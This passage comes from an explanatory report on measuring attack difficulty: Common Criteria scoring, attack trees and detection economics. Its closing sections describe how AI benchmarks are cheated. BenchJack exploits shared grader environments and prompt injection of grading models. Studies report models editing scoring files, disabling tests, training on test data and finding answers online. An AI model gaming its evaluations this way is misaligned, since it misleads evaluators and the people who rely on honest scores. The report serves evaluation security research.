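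ENISA adds the two columns together and uses higher thresholds. A total of 31 or more means that the product resists High attackers, 25–30 Moderate, 21–24 Enhanced-Basic and 16–20 Basic. A total of 15 or less earns no rating. (There are a few extra values for extreme cases, such as attacks lasting over four months.)

On this scale, finding the signing-key attack might score 3 for time, 5 for expertise, 4 for knowledge and 3 for equipment, for a total of 15. If a proficient person with the script and the same kind of equipment could then repeat the attack within a week, that adds 4 for time, 2 for expertise and 4 for equipment, for a total of 10. The combined total is again 25, but on this scale the device would be resistant only to Moderate attackers and would fail AVA_VAN.5. A total therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which scale it comes from.

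If the manufacturer had put the same key in every device, the total would drop to 15 and the device would get no rating. ENISA's general rule is that repeating an attack earns no points when the first attack has already exposed a master key common to all copies, because the script can include the key.

ENISA also adds points for special test samples. To save time, a laboratory may use a copy with some protections switched off, or one whose secret it already knows. If a real attacker could get such a sample only by theft or bribery, using it can add as many as 9 points to the score for finding the attack. The laboratory also estimates the total for an attacker without the sample, and normally uses the lower total.

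Certifiers now apply the smartcard method well beyond smartcards. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) argues that the method fits connected devices poorly. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that develops standards for secure devices. The method concentrates on physical attacks because smartcards often hold shared keys and are hard to update. Connected devices often have individual keys and regular updates. The attacks that matter most for them usually come over a network, where the number of copies of the device an attacker destroys is irrelevant.

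### How far a rating falls after publication

The general scale does not separate the effort of finding an attack from that of repeating it, so a total score can become outdated as soon as somebody publishes the method. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, calculated how far the score could fall for car components. They used the example scale in ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard. That scale derives from the Common Criteria method. For each of four attacks, they compared someone who has to develop it with someone who follows the published procedure. They assumed that both have unlimited access, as the car's owner would.

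| Attack | First attacker | Follower | Change in Common Criteria bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory through an open maintenance port | 4 | 3 | Stays Basic |
| Disturbing the power supply to defeat an access check | 14 | 8 | Moderate to Basic |
| Working out a key from the chip's power consumption | 14 | 8 | Moderate to Basic |
| Disrupting a start-up or update check with an electromagnetic pulse | 27 | 11 | Beyond High to Enhanced-Basic |

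All four figures assume components without specific protection against the attack. Breier and Hou chose the factor values from published attacks and didn't time any attackers, so the table shows how sensitive the scale is, not how much easier a typical attack becomes. The car industry's steps for time also exaggerate the largest fall, because they jump from 4 points for up to one month to 17 for up to six months, whereas Common Criteria has steps in between. If the first attacker needed two months for the electromagnetic attack, the total under Common Criteria would be 17, and publication would cut it by 6 points instead of 16, which is still enough to lower the total by a band.

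The signing-key attack's score could fall even further than that, because publication may reveal the manufacturer's sensitive information as well as the method. If a follower needs a week, is only proficient, and uses the same access and equipment, the total would be 1 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 12, which is Enhanced-Basic. A device that met AVA_VAN.5 before publication would then fail AVA_VAN.3, even though the device hadn't changed.

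Breier and Hou therefore recommend scoring a known attack from the start by how hard it is for someone following instructions, unless there is evidence that every copy of the product needs fresh work. They note that cars can stay in service for well over a decade. The same argument applies to a log that a company must keep for ten years, since a forger who can't extract the key today may be able to follow instructions later.

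Certifiers partly address this problem. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security asks for a new search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days have passed between the vulnerability assessment and the final report. Under the EU scheme, certificate holders are expected to assess each new vulnerability that applies to their product after certification, although Malacario and colleagues describe the process as time-consuming. Certificates typically last five years, which is long enough for an unknown attack to become widely available.

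### How much depends on judgement

Critics complain that two competent laboratories could give the same attack different totals. Malacario and colleagues repeat an earlier criticism that the methodology is too generic, abstract and subjective. Breier and Hou cite complaints from the car industry that the method gives inconsistent results, particularly because analysts interpret the window of opportunity so differently.

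Even the official worked example is open to dispute. In it, users choose a code of four to six digits, without repeated digits or simple sequences. The worst case is a four-digit code, which has 5,026 possibilities. The system allows five guesses every five minutes, so guessing the code takes an attacker 2,513 minutes on average, or about 42 hours. Common Criteria gives this attack a total of 1, for a layman with standard equipment, no inside knowledge and easy access. But a few days of work scores 1 by itself, and easy access should add another 1, making the total 2. Under the standard's definition, 42 hours at the terminal is too long to count as easy access, and moderate access would bring the total to 5.

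This disagreement doesn't affect the verdict, because any total below 10 fails every level. Near a boundary, it could decide whether a product gets its certificate. The High band covers only five totals, from 20 to 24, while rating access as difficult rather than moderate adds six points. Two analysts assessing the signing key will disagree about whether it passes AVA_VAN.5 if one thinks the work takes two weeks and the other thinks it takes a month.

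Common Criteria describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and lets laboratories choose intermediate ones. Defenders of the method can also point to ENISA's rules for disputes, under which the laboratory must justify its values in its report, the developer can challenge them, and the certification body decides if they still disagree. ENISA has also replaced some judgements with price thresholds. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 normally counts as standard, and equipment that costs over €200,000 as bespoke.

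Such rules make ratings more consistent but cannot make an estimate accurate. ENISA says that a laboratory is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, so any longer time is an extrapolation and needs measurements to support it. Breier and Hou propose a stricter rule for the most serious attacks on car hardware, under which the analyst assumes that a component has no special resistance until test results exist. This rule would probably help with logging devices too, because it stops a manufacturer from gaining points for untested protection.

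### Adding time to expertise

Adding the points treats different kinds of difficulty as interchangeable. An attack that takes a lone expert more than six months, but needs only public information, unlimited access and a laptop, scores 19 for time and 6 for expertise. Its total of 25 is the same as that of the signing-key attack, which takes a month but needs confidential information. A patient outsider might manage the long attack but never get the information for the short one, while an employee of the manufacturer might find the short one much easier. A defender choosing between hiding the design and limiting access needs to see the separate scores as well as the total.

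Adding the factor scores makes sense if attackers really trade one factor for another. Common Criteria notes that they often can, since an expert or better equipment can save time. This doesn't justify the particular scores, which treat an expert as equivalent to somewhat less than two months of work.

The method is also less reliable for attacks that combine several weaknesses. O'Donoghue describes an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor that used four weaknesses. Finding each one scored only 6 to 8 points, though successful remote attacks of this kind are rare. ENISA's rules give the entire path one score, and normally count only the highest level of expertise, knowledge and equipment along it. A long chain may therefore score little more than its hardest step, apart from points for the extra time. Scores can also be too high. Common Criteria warns that several weaknesses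 with high individual ratings can be easier to exploit together.

Breier and Hou offer a way to compare some attacks without adding up their factor scores. One attack path "dominates" another if it is no harder on any of the five factors and can cause at least as much damage. The dominated path adds nothing to the risk until someone blocks the other.

In the signing-key example, an administrator who can feed false entries to the device may be able to get them signed in an afternoon without extracting the key. This path is easier on every factor, so if it can produce the same false log, protecting the key more strongly does not stop that administrator. If the device adds its own trustworthy time to each entry, however, the administrator cannot backdate entries this way, and extracting the key may still be worthwhile. Comparing attacks factor by factor also leaves many pairs unranked. The lone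 expert's attack needs more time than the original signing-key attack but less information, so ranking the two requires a decision about how to weigh time against information.

### Effort without consequences

The scale measures how hard an attack is, not how much damage it does. Malacario and colleagues explain that Common Criteria assumes the greatest possible impact in every case. A key that signs the log of one test computer therefore gets the same 25 points as a key that signs every safety record a company produces. The totals don't help someone decide which device to replace first.

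The usual reply is that effort and impact are separate questions, and that the buyer can judge impact better than the laboratory can. A hospital and a games company may use the same device for records of very different value, and each can choose the AVA_VAN level that suits it. The car industry rates the difficulty of an attack and the damage separately, then combines them into a risk value. Malacario and colleagues want to help owners prioritise by linking attack potential to CVSS, a widely used score for the severity of software vulnerabilities.

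For audit logs, it seems right to score effort separately from risk, as long as nobody mistakes the effort score for a measure of risk. Keeping them separate is harder when one successful attack opens many devices. ENISA's rule for shared master keys lowers the effort score because every attack after the first takes almost no effort.

### Certified products that failed

The most damaging objection is that people have broken certified products, sometimes with few resources. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former laboratory tester's study of failures in Common Criteria, lists three critical vulnerabilities in products certified at high assurance levels. ROCA was a flaw in how some security chips generated keys. TPM-Fail was a timing leak that exposed signing keys in chips that protect computers, and Minerva was a similar leak in smartcards and cryptographic software.

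Certifiers can answer that a certificate doesn't claim a product is free of vulnerabilities. As Patel explains, it covers only one product version in one configuration, tested against a written list of requirements, and excludes features outside the agreed boundary. A later successful attack may also have required more effort than the certified level assumed. Patel does not score the three vulnerabilities, so it is unclear whether the laboratories misjudged the effort or missed the weaknesses. He also makes no claim about how often certified products fail, and three well-known cases cannot establish the rate.

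This defence does not work for the card-payment terminals that Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson broke at the University of Cambridge and described in *Thinking Inside the Box*. They bought two widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, online for under $20 each. Both had passed a Visa assessment that required a terminal to meet one of four requirements: defeating the tamper detection had to cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or inserting a device to steal PINs had to cost more than $25,000, take more than ten hours, or lead to detection.

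On the Ingenico, the researchers pushed a bent paperclip through a hole in a compartment at the back and touched the line that carried data between the customer's card and the terminal. The line was unencrypted, so they could read the PIN and enough card details to copy the magnetic strip. On the Dione, they drilled a tiny hole and used a needle. With practice, they could make the connection in minutes. They repeated the paperclip attack for a BBC programme on a terminal from a London shop, and the tamper detection didn't react.

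The $25,000 figure was Visa's and not part of the attack potential scale. But the Ingenico had also passed an assessment under the Common Criteria name for APACS, the UK banks' trade association, whose requirements covered devices for tapping PINs, so the certificate was supposed to cover this attack. On the general scale, an attack that a proficient person found in up to a week, with public information, easy access and standard equipment, would score about 5 points. A terminal with that weakness should fail every level from AVA_VAN.1 upwards.

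The arithmetic would have given the right answer if the laboratory had scored this attack. Drimer and colleagues found that most of the individual protections worked as intended. The terminals guarded the banks' keys fairly well but left the customer's data exposed a few millimetres away. A laboratory that checks each protection separately can miss such a gap. It may also have little incentive to look for one, because the manufacturer usually chooses and pays the laboratory, according to the economic research that Patel draws on.

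## Money, conspirators and chance of detection as measures of difficulty

Attack potential points show whether a product passes, but they can't be compared with the value of a bonus or a contract. A company tempted to falsify an evaluation would probably consider how much it would cost, how many people would have to keep the secret, and how likely they are to be caught. Analysts use all three to measure difficulty, and the same attacks can rank differently on each.

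### Money and hours

A cost in dollars is easy to compare with a gain. Tampering that costs $50,000 is cheap if it wins a $10 million contract, but an employee who wants to save a $5,000 bonus would never pay that much. The cost also depends on the attacker, since an outsider may have to hire the kind of experts the company already employs. Some things an attacker needs, such as a colleague's silence, may not be for sale.

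Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years finding ways to defeat security seals, that is, to open a seal and then close or replace it without detection. Los Alamos National Laboratory (1997) reported that the team had defeated all 94 kinds of seal it had studied, from cheap adhesive tape to expensive electronic devices. Johnston and Garcia (2002), in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, put the total at 289 defeats of 198 designs.

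Johnston and Garcia separate the effort of devising an attack from the effort of carrying it out, as ENISA does for smartcards. If a tool that writes believable evaluation transcripts costs $20,000 to develop and $50 per log to use, the first forged log costs $20,050, but the average over 400 logs is $100.

Even careful measurements can overstate the difficulty of an attack. Clients often gave the Los Alamos team a single seal and wanted it back undamaged, whereas a thief can practise on many because most manufacturers give samples away. Assessors also can't tell whether they have found the cheapest attack, so the lowest cost they find is only an upper limit on what a similar attacker needs to spend.

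### Counting the people who must know

The Brennan Center's *The Machinery of Democracy* (2006), a study of three kinds of US voting system, measures the difficulty of an attack by the number of "informed participants" it needs, meaning people who know enough about the attack to foil or expose it. A technician who unknowingly installs corrupted software doesn't count.

The study's task force collected more than 120 threats and asked how many informed participants it would take to reverse a close election for governor. It invented a state, Pennasota, by combining the 2004 presidential results from ten closely contested states, which gave the winner a margin of about 80,000 votes. For each attack, the experts listed the necessary steps and estimated the smallest number of people who could carry out each step. They then worked out how many times the attackers would have to repeat the attack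 to change the result. Election officials reviewed the steps and the numbers.

By this measure, the easiest attacks put corrupt software into the voting machines. Paper records were of doubtful value unless someone compared them with the electronic totals. Routine audits of a random sample would force an attacker to involve hundreds more informed participants. At the time, 26 states required paper records, but only 12 of those required regular audits.

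Some attacks get around a safeguard without adding conspirators. The corrupt software could also print the wrong choice on the voter's paper slip, so that the paper and electronic records agree. This works if few voters read their slips. The task force proposed counting cancelled slips during the audit, since even a small share of voters checking their slips would cancel an unusual number of them.

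Counting the people an attack needs reflects a risk that its price does not, because each extra conspirator may talk, ask for more money or make a mistake. But the count does not measure skill. A brilliant programmer and a careless clerk each count as one person, even though the task force expected the software attack to be technically and financially challenging. The count also depends on how an organisation divides its work. If one engineer at an AI company runs the harness, stores the results and writes the report, one conspirator is enough. If three people share those jobs and actually check each other's work, the attack needs all three.

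### Attack trees

Most attacks consist of several steps, and most goals can be reached in several ways. In 1999 the security expert Bruce Schneier popularised the attack tree, a diagram that shows both. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the ways to reach it branch out below. The attacker needs to complete only one of a set of alternative branches, but all of a set of joint steps. The analyst estimates the difficulty of the lowest steps first and then works upwards.

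Where an attacker has alternatives, the analyst uses the branch that is easiest by the chosen measure. When an attack requires several steps, the rule for combining them depends on the measure. The analyst adds up the costs. The attacker needs enough skill for the hardest step, since someone who can do that can usually do the rest. The analyst counts each conspirator once, even if that person helps with several steps.

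Suppose an outside evaluator tests a model on the company's own machines, and a manager at the company wants to inflate the published score. The figures in this tree are illustrative.

| Step or complete path | Cost | Skill | Who must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe the evaluator's analyst | $200,000 | Layman | Manager, analyst |
| Rewrite the grades and transcripts | $20,000 | Proficient | Analyst |
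| **Path: bribe and rewrite** | **$220,000** | **Proficient** | **2 people** |
| Copy the test items from the company's machines | $10,000 | Expert | Manager, systems engineer |
| Buy the test items from a contractor | $60,000 | Layman | Manager, contractor |
| Train the model on the answers | $40,000 | Expert | Systems engineer, researcher |
| **Path: copy and train** | **$50,000** | **Expert** | **3 people** |
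| **Path: buy and train** | **$100,000** | **Expert** | **4 people** |

The copying path needs three people, since the systems engineer takes part in both steps and should be counted only once. Copying the items is the cheapest path, while bribing the analyst needs the fewest people. Keeping only the cheapest path would leave the bribe out of the assessment, so it is better to keep both until someone decides which measure matters more.

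The tree also shows how much a safeguard helps. If the evaluator moves the test to its own machines, the company can no longer copy the test items. The cheapest path then costs $100,000 instead of $50,000, but two people can still falsify the result through bribery. Requiring a second analyst to approve the grades would address that. This analysis doesn't cover paths missing from the tree, such as submitting a different model from the one on sale.

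Experts' sense of difficulty may not follow these rules. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), Miller, Appleby and colleagues asked 39 security professionals to rank ten attacks on a fictional government system and to rate the 26 steps in them. They tested which way of combining the step ratings best reproduced each person's ranking for the four members of the most consistent group. An average that gave extra weight to the hardest steps did best, with a correlation of 0.86 against 0.84 for a plain average, but that difference means little with only four people.

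Averages are also a poor way to estimate what an attacker must spend. One expert's ratings for the five steps of an attack averaged 39 out of 100. Adding a sixth step rated 10 would lower the average to 34, even though the attacker would have more work to do.

### When tampering pays

None of these measures includes the chance of getting caught. Let B be the gain from tampering, C its cost, P the penalty and d the chance of detection. A tamperer who is caught loses the gain and pays the penalty, so on average tampering pays if

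(1 − d)B − dP − C > 0

which is the same as

d < (B − C) / (B + P).

If the gain B is $10 million, the cost C is $50,000 and the penalty P is $20 million, the break-even chance of detection is 9.95/30, or about 33%. Making the attack ten times as expensive lowers this only to about 32%, whereas doubling the penalty lowers it to about 20%. When the gain is so much larger than the cost, raising the cost does little to deter attackers. Raising it matters far more when the gain is small, since nobody would spend $500,000 to gain $60,000.

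In the $10 million example, suppose one of a company's 200 evaluations is false and an auditor repeats 20 of them. Even if repeating the false one always exposes it, the company still gains almost $7 million on average. The auditor would have to repeat 67 of the 200 to make tampering unprofitable on average.

The formula also gives a way to compare money with conspirators. If, for illustration, each conspirator has an independent 5% chance of exposing the plot and nothing else can expose it, the chance of detection is about 10% with two people and 14% with three. In the tree above, bribing the analyst would then bring in about $6.9 million on average and copying the test items about $5.7 million, although bribery costs over four times as much. With eight conspirators, tampering would no longer pay. The risks are unlikely to be independent, though, because people who fear the same boss may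 all stay silent, and one who talks may encourage the others.

The chance of detection is hard to measure because it depends on how carefully someone looks. Johnston and Garcia grade each seal defeat by the most careful inspection it would escape, from a routine check to advanced forensic analysis. About 15% of their 289 defeats would have escaped every detection method they knew of. They also warn that tests can make inspectors look better than they are, because managers tend to send their best people, who know they are being tested and are unusually alert. Inspectors who become more suspicious can catch more tampering, but they will also accuse more honest people.

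Detection also has to lead to action. The Brennan Center warns that attacks can still succeed if officials find fraud but have no effective procedure for responding. If investigators act on only half of the cases they detect, the chance of detection in the example would have to be about 66% to make tampering unprofitable. The formula also assumes that a tamperer who is caught loses the whole gain. A company that had already won customers with a false score might keep half the gain, which would raise the break-even chance of detection from 33% to about 40%.

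The formula leaves out several other things. The gain may go to the company while the penalty falls on an employee. B should include only what tampering adds, because the model might have passed anyway. Some attempts fail unnoticed, and the attacker may try again. People also act on the chance of detection they believe in, which may be far from the real one, and many would refuse to cheat at any odds. A foreign government may be impossible to penalize, and it is unclear what a penalty would mean for a model that tampers with its own test. The formula also leaves out the harm to people who rely on the false result, so a regulator can't use it to decide how much to spend on preventing tampering.

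### Why a severity score does not measure effort

Using an existing score would take less time than estimating all these quantities. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software weaknesses from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, four of its eight base metrics describe how an attacker exploits the weakness: from where, under what conditions, with what access rights, and whether another person must act. Three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, called scope, records whether the effects spread beyond the vulnerable component.

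A CVSS score measures severity, so a weakness can score higher because it does more damage, even if it is no easier to exploit. None of the eight metrics measures hours, money or equipment. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, warns against using it to measure risk, as Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) note in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares CVSS with EPSS, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a weakness. When sorted into categories, the two scores agreed no better than chance.

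In 2026, Malacario and colleagues tried to derive attack potential from CVSS by leaving out the damage and using only the four metrics for exploiting a weakness. Each has a numerical value, and CVSS combines them as

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction.

The result ranges from 0.12 for the hardest weaknesses to 3.89 for the easiest. Malacario and colleagues drew a straight line between these extremes, assigning 24 attack potential points to the hardest and 0 to the easiest. They tested it on 20 vulnerabilities that a single evaluator at their agency's laboratory had found. The line gave the right attack potential band for 12 of them, too high a band for four and too low for the other four. That is better than guessing, but too unreliable to decide whether a product keeps its certificate. Overestimating the effort is the more dangerous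 error, because a certifier might then dismiss a usable weakness as residual.

The method works especially badly for insiders. Suppose a flaw lets anyone logged in to a results server as an administrator change scores without leaving a trace. With local access, low complexity, high privileges and no help from another user, its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85, or about 0.80. The line converts this to almost 20 points, in the High band. That rating may be reasonable for an outsider, but not for an existing administrator.

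### How well experts agree

Every measure so far depends on someone's judgement. Researchers have studied such judgements most closely for CVSS, which is supposed to give the same score no matter who uses it. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score four weaknesses each. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% said the route of attack was "network" and 30% said "local". On scope, raters split roughly 60 to 40 for all five weaknesses studied, and agreement was close to zero after correcting for chance. The researchers deliberately picked metrics that experts found troublesome, so these results probably overstate disagreement on CVSS as a whole.

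Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the weaknesses, and 68% of them changed the severity rating of at least one. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. Consulting the official documents helped, but about 30% of the participants had never read them.

Professional experience gave only a limited advantage in another experiment. Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, gave 73 people 90 minutes to score 30 weaknesses and compared their scores with the official ones. The participants were 19 security professionals, 19 students with security training and 35 computer science students without it. On attack complexity, the professionals and the security students were both wrong 35% of the time, and the other students 47%. The professionals did clearly better than the security students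 on only one metric, whether an attack needs another person's action. None of the participants had used this version of CVSS before, so regular users might make fewer mistakes.

The information given to raters also affects their answers. In *Identifying Relevant Information Cues for Vulnerability Assessment Using CVSS*, Allodi, Banescu and colleagues (2018) had 67 students score 16 weaknesses with different amounts of background information. Details of how an attack worked reduced errors on several metrics, but information about known exploits and incidents increased them. News of a recent attack could similarly mislead someone rating the difficulty of tampering.

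The exercise by Miller and colleagues is closer to the problem of tampering, because the experts ranked attacks by how hard they were to carry out undetected. Most experts thought one attack was fairly easy, but its rankings covered every place from first to tenth. The experts worked in seven groups of four to eight, and the groups' average rankings agreed strongly. Stealth may itself be a source of uncertainty. *Exploring how Component Factors and their Uncertainty Affect Judgements of Risk* (2019), a study of experts' difficulty ratings, found that experts were least sure of a step's overall difficulty when they thought going unnoticed would be hard but weren't certain.

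Raters may agree much more closely than they do on CVSS if they follow a fixed procedure. For *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a system that lets AI agents make payments, eight people rated threats after two practice examples. They filled in 21 factors for each threat without calculating a score or choosing a severity band. Two raters' answers led to the same band 92% of the time. This figure isn't corrected for chance, and two raters can disagree on several factors and still land in the same band.

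A single expert's rating of tampering difficulty therefore deserves little confidence. Several people should rate each step independently, using the same instructions and practice examples, and the published result should include the range of their ratings as well as the average. The range shows whether a disagreement matters. In the tree, if estimates for copying the test items run from $5,000 to $50,000, the whole path costs between $45,000 and $90,000 and is still the cheapest. If one rater says $100,000, buying the items becomes cheaper, and the raters need to find out why they disagree.

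Raters can agree on an estimate that is wrong. Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, warns that manufacturers, vendors and users typically overestimate, often greatly, how hard their seals are to defeat. Averaging estimates can't remove a bias that all the raters share, but attempting the attack a few times might reveal it.

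## How much effort it takes to change an AI evaluation score

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, used a tool called BenchJack to measure how easily ten popular benchmarks for AI agents can be cheated. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

### An attacker with the tested model's access

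BenchJack directs a coding agent, in this case Anthropic's Claude Code, through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark works, including where the tested model runs and what the grader reads. It then searches the code for known types of flaw. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it, checks which tasks still fail, and revises the exploit until the score stops rising.

The exploit had to start the benchmark in the official way, without changing its files beforehand, and could use only information and actions available to a model during the test. These rules exclude the easiest tampering, such as editing the stored average. But BenchJack could read the benchmark's source code before designing the exploit, whereas a tested model may see only its tasks. The results therefore apply best to a developer who studies a public benchmark and then trains or instructs a model to exploit it.

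Nine lines of code were enough to get a passing result on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs the tests in the same environment as the agent's repair, so a file added with the repair could change every reported result to a pass. AgentBench, a mixed collection, was the only benchmark where BenchJack did not exploit most of the tasks. It exploited 300 of 903, all of the same type.

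The near-perfect score on WebArena, a test of web browsing, came from a setup that a company running the test itself could arrange but a model under test normally couldn't. WebArena uses a second language model to grade some answers, and the program that stood in for the tested model also replied in place of the grading model, so it could approve its own answers.

Most of these attacks would get a low total on the Common Criteria scale. The source code is public, anyone can run the benchmarks as often as they like, and the only equipment needed is a computer and a commercial coding agent, so knowledge, opportunity and equipment all score 0. Wang and colleagues counted tasks rather than hours, but if an expert needed a week to find an exploit, the total would be 7. That is in the Basic band, and a system open to an attack in that band fails every level. Repeating the attack from published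 code in an afternoon would score 0.

### Eight kinds of flaw

BenchJack reported 219 separate flaws across the ten benchmarks. Wang and colleagues sort them into eight classes:

- poor isolation between the agent and the grader
- answers shipped with the test
- graders that run code supplied by the agent
- grading models that obey instructions hidden in an answer
- weak text matching
- gaps in the scoring logic
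- trust in output that the agent can alter
- unnecessary permissions for the agent

Poor isolation means the agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change files or programs the grader depends on. In FrontierSWE, a set of 17 long programming tasks, the agent could write a top score into the results file before the grader ran. It could also replace the program meant to calculate the real score. The exploit got full marks on every task.

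A benchmark can expose its answers unintentionally. MLE-bench consists of 75 machine-learning competitions, with hidden test sets made by splitting public data. The split was the same every time, so anyone who downloaded the original data and repeated the split could recover the hidden answers. This worked on 74 of the 75. Locking the answer folder didn't prevent it, because the attacker never needed to open the folder.

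The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how exposed it is, because one flaw that affects the whole benchmark can matter more than dozens that each affect a single task. Most of the 219 flaws were of one of these two kinds. Poor isolation was less common than some other classes of flaw, but it tended to expose every task at once.

### The April demonstration

The same group had attacked eight benchmarks in April 2026, a month before the BenchJack study. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the group's agent scored 100% on five and roughly 100% on a sixth. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use.

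The May study extended this work and shares most of its authors, so it is not independent confirmation. The two also have at least one benchmark in common, OSWorld, where the exploited share rose from 73% to 100%. A summary on the news aggregator daily.dev lists seven kinds of flaw from the April post and describes BenchJack as forthcoming. The May study added an eighth kind, unnecessary permissions, and tested whether the benchmarks could be repaired.

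### What repair achieved

Wang and colleagues gave a second coding agent the working exploit and the list of flaws, and told it to fix the benchmark. Almost all the original exploits then stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, it often found a new exploit.

| Benchmark | Tasks exploited at first | Tasks exploited after one repair | What kept the second attack cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
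| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | Agent and grader still shared an environment |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% | Public data still revealed the answers |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% | Agent could replace a program the grader used |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% | Agent could replace the testing software |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | Grader trusted text the agent could forge |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% | Agent's code ran inside the grader |
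| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% | Grader trusted text the agent could forge |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% | Some checks still ran in the agent's environment |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | Declaring a task impossible could earn full marks |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% | One answer could list many possible solutions |

Only the last four repairs cut the exploited share by more than half. On these four benchmarks, the researchers ran three rounds of attack and repair. The share fell below 10% on all four and reached zero on OSWorld and WebArena. Wang and colleagues summarise this as a fall from near 100%, which is true of three of the benchmarks, but AgentBench started at 33%.

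A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits, and a skilled person might still find one. Claude Code carried out both the attacks and the repairs, so both may have missed the same flaws.

### Scripted attacks and unprompted behaviour

BenchJack measures what a determined attacker can do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show models using these exploits in ordinary tests, and that a model might find some of them hard to devise.

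In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The agent could edit the training code, and the program that calculated its score was in the same folder. It could therefore raise its score by improving its model, rewriting that program or training on the test data.

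The researchers compared four levels of protection. A scripted attacker tried both forms of cheating in 120 runs per level for each of two language models. Other agents, told only to improve the score, did 240 runs per level for each model.

| Protection | Scripted attacker falsifies the score | Scripted attacker trains on test data | Unprompted agents compromise the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
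| Score comes from a separate, clean copy of the grader | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Training code cannot read the test data | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attack took little effort because the agent had write access to the grader. Removing that access stopped this attack completely but did not protect the test data. Using a clean grader as a defence also increased the typical running time for the unprompted agents by 25–31%.

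The 50% figure deserves some caution. It may mean that one agent design always edited the grader and the other never did, since each design accounted for half the runs and the figure was the same for both language models. The models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, were also small. Any edit to the grading file counted as an attempt, even if the agent showed no sign of planning to cheat, although many of the edits did raise the reported score above the true one.

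### Cheating in real evaluations

CAISI's figures come from evaluations it ran on more capable models for its own work. Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search old transcripts for cases where a model had succeeded by cheating.

| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of logs | What made it cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness | 4.8% | The grader accepted a crash as success |
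| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% | Internet access |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that tests passed | 0.2% | The model could edit the checks |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% | Internet access |

All four rates are lower bounds, since the search may have missed some cases. They are shares of all logs, including those in which the model failed. If a model solved only a tenth of the CVE-Bench tasks, for example, a rate of 4.8% would mean nearly half its successes came from cheating.

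Other evaluators have found much higher rates of cheating. NIST describes a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who made impossible versions of common benchmarks to see whether models would cheat. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. When the evaluation company Scale AI blocked models from Hugging Face, a website that hosted many of the benchmarks they were solving, their performance fell by about 15%.

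These rates can't be combined into one estimate of how often models cheat, because the tasks and the models' access differ. A model can pass an impossible task only by cheating, but it has little reason to look for a shortcut on an easy one. Cheating also depends on what the model can access. According to Buntz, METR found that older models such as OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in up to 100% of runs on certain tasks where they could see the scoring function.

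### An evaluation designed to resist cheating

The most recent evidence comes from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark whose designers expected models to cheat. It has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, on which agents work for 4 to 18 hours. When an agent submits its work, a separate grader with no internet connection collects only the files the task requires. It uses its own clean copy of the checking code and tests the work on cases the agent has never seen.

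Before the designers accepted a task, they told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the engineering. In some trials, the agents could read the grader's source code. This is a harder test than most benchmarks go through before release.

Fourteen models then attempted every task eight times, for 2,912 runs in total. Language models read every run, and people checked each suspected exploit. They found exploit attempts in 38 runs, or 1.3%. Ten of these were less clear-cut cases in which a model reused example designs instead of building new ones from drawings. Without them, the rate would be 1.0%.

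No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. One model, Inkling, tried to hide edits outside the permitted area by altering a program that collected its changes, but the grader used its own copy of the program. GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to reconstruct hidden answers by guessing the numbers used to generate them. Eight other attempts did earn points, six of them by reusing the example designs. Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero, which lowered models' averages by at most 0.13 points and did not change the rankings.

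More capable models did not consistently cheat more. Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked in the middle, attempted to cheat most often, at a rate of 5.3%, mostly on a single task. The two weakest models, Inkling and Beam, had rates of 4.8% and 4.3%. DeepSeek's model also scored poorly, but the reviewers counted no attempts by it. These results don't settle whether cheating will become more common as models improve, which NIST (2025) considers possible, because models may also make fewer attempts when they can't reach the grader.

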